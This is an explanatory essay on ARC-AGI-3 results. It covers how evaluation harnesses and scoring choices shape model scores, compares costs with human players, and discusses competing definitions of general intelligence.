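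The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. With the other harness, the Provider Adapter, the model keeps its reasoning, and the record is compressed into a summary when it gets too long. OpenAI found in July that its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which also discarded the oldest moves once the record grew too long. With both memory features turned on, the same model no longer had to work out the game afresh on every turn. It scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as much.

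According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that standard settings without any company's special features keep comparisons fair. This is a good reason to use the standard harness to compare companies' models. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier and did not have to rely on notes. ARC Prize now publishes both results, though it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness too.

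The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for announcing the "AGI era" based on Astra's 99.9% score. The harness explains part of that score, but the headline overstates its role. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on easier games with similar memory features. With the standard harness, the private-set score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Many people compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which exaggerates the improvement because the two scores come from different harnesses.

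The squared scoring also makes the gap between Astra's two results hard to interpret. A model that completed every level but took 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. A model that failed more than a third of the games but played the rest perfectly could get the same score, even though that would be a serious weakness and the extra actions only a minor inefficiency.

### When the harness does the thinking

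A harness that only preserves a model's memory is different from one that contains a strategy for the games. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released software that has no intelligence but scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

Most cases are less clear. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model search its own history with code. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that success with a specially designed harness may not carry over to unfamiliar games. Later designs did better. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. Claude models older than Astra reached about 99% this way. But the paper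 used only the public games, and reran any game that scored below 80% with another model, keeping the better result.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports a score of 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for a system that was built on an open model and ran on a single graphics processor without internet access. The system kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code that it could consult later. Frieder attributes the result to many separate choices in design and training. So a large part of the skill came from people who had prepared the system for this kind of game. Such preparation is useful engineering, but Chollet's definition of intelligence was meant to subtract the skill it adds.

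### Later scores

By December 2026, several models scored close to the maximum. The table combines results from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

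(ARC Prize's list doesn't label the harness behind Claude's 97.7%, but the score is too high to be the standard result.)

Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter, so even the order of the models depends on the harness. The Provider Adapter scores are now saturated, so a model that needed half as many actions as GPT-6.2 Astra would get the same 100%.

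Smaller models fall far short of this. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the gap must come from the scoring, which gives little credit for slow or incomplete play. But ARC Prize also noticed a nearly on-off pattern in leading models, in which a model that has figured out how a game works usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

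### What a full score leaves open

ARC Prize had warned at the launch that a full score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it repeated the warning for Astra. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world mostly doesn't. The warning is consistent with the foundation's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that can't learn simple games as well as people do doesn't meet that definition, but one that can might still be unable to learn nursing or carpentry.

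Another gap is that ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a system learns within a session, but not long-term memory storage, on which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero. A person who has beaten a game will probably still know how to play it a week later, but Astra would know only if someone had saved its record of the game.

The result also depends on which resource we count. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each success. Since they solved 42% of the public games they tried, a solved game cost about $35. Astra therefore used fewer actions than people but cost roughly ten times as much. The number of actions matters more when each one is costly or dangerous, as for an engineer who can crash only a few prototypes, while money matters more to somebody who wants cheap results in a simulator.

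### Scientists and specialists

Michael Timothy Bennett, who works on the theory of AGI, would count energy as well as experience. In a 2025 overview of the field, he treats intelligence as adaptation with limited resources and defines AGI as an artificial scientist, a system that can plan and carry out useful research. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. If just 1% of Astra's cost was for electricity at the same price, Astra used about 5,000 times as much energy as the player's brain.

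Bennett's target is more demanding than ARC-AGI-3 because a scientist has to choose which questions to ask. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't establish that AI has met this target, since people picked the problem and an expert guided the work. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version of its benchmark in early 2027 that tests whether AI can invent new ideas, which would bring the benchmark closer to Bennett's target. Bennett's definition still uses a human reference point, though, and doesn't specify how good a scientist the system has to match.

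Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and colleagues argued in 2026 that human intelligence is itself specialised, because evolution equipped people to survive in one kind of world. They say we seem general to ourselves largely because most of the problems we think of are ones people can understand. Majumdar makes a similar point, but LeCun and colleagues also propose aiming instead for AI that can quickly learn to surpass people at important tasks and can do useful things that people can't.

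To see what they mean, suppose that a fixed formula scrambled the positions of all 4,096 cells in ARC-AGI-3's games before the player saw them, in the same way every turn. The screen would contain the same information, and the program for each game would be only slightly longer, so Legg and Hutter's measure would give the two versions similar weights. People would find the scrambled games almost impossible, because what they know about objects and shapes would no longer help. A learner without that knowledge would find both versions equally hard. It might well beat every human on the scrambled games, but ARC Prize would not have included them, because it kept only games that at least two people had solved.

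People therefore determine three parts of ARC-AGI-3's measure: the priors, the choice of games and the baseline. That doesn't make it a bad test, because most of what we want AI to learn takes place in a world of objects. A system that was equally good at scrambled and unscrambled games would be wasting much of its ability on problems nobody has.

Universal intelligence is the only one of these definitions that needs no human reference. Legg and Veness call it "non-anthropocentric", which is accurate for the formula itself. In practice, a person still has to choose the programming language, and a bad choice can rank a foolish agent near the top. ARC-AGI-3 does use a human reference, but anyone can examine how the players did.

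ARC Prize could easily replace the human baseline with the fewest actions that a player who knew the rules would need to complete a level, which it already estimates. Suppose that number is 20, the human baseline is 60, and two models take 30 and 24 actions. Both models get the maximum under the present scoring, but they would score 67% and 83% against the optimum. A newcomer couldn't count on 100%, because finding out the rules also takes actions. The scale would keep showing improvements after AI had passed the human players, though people would still have chosen the games.
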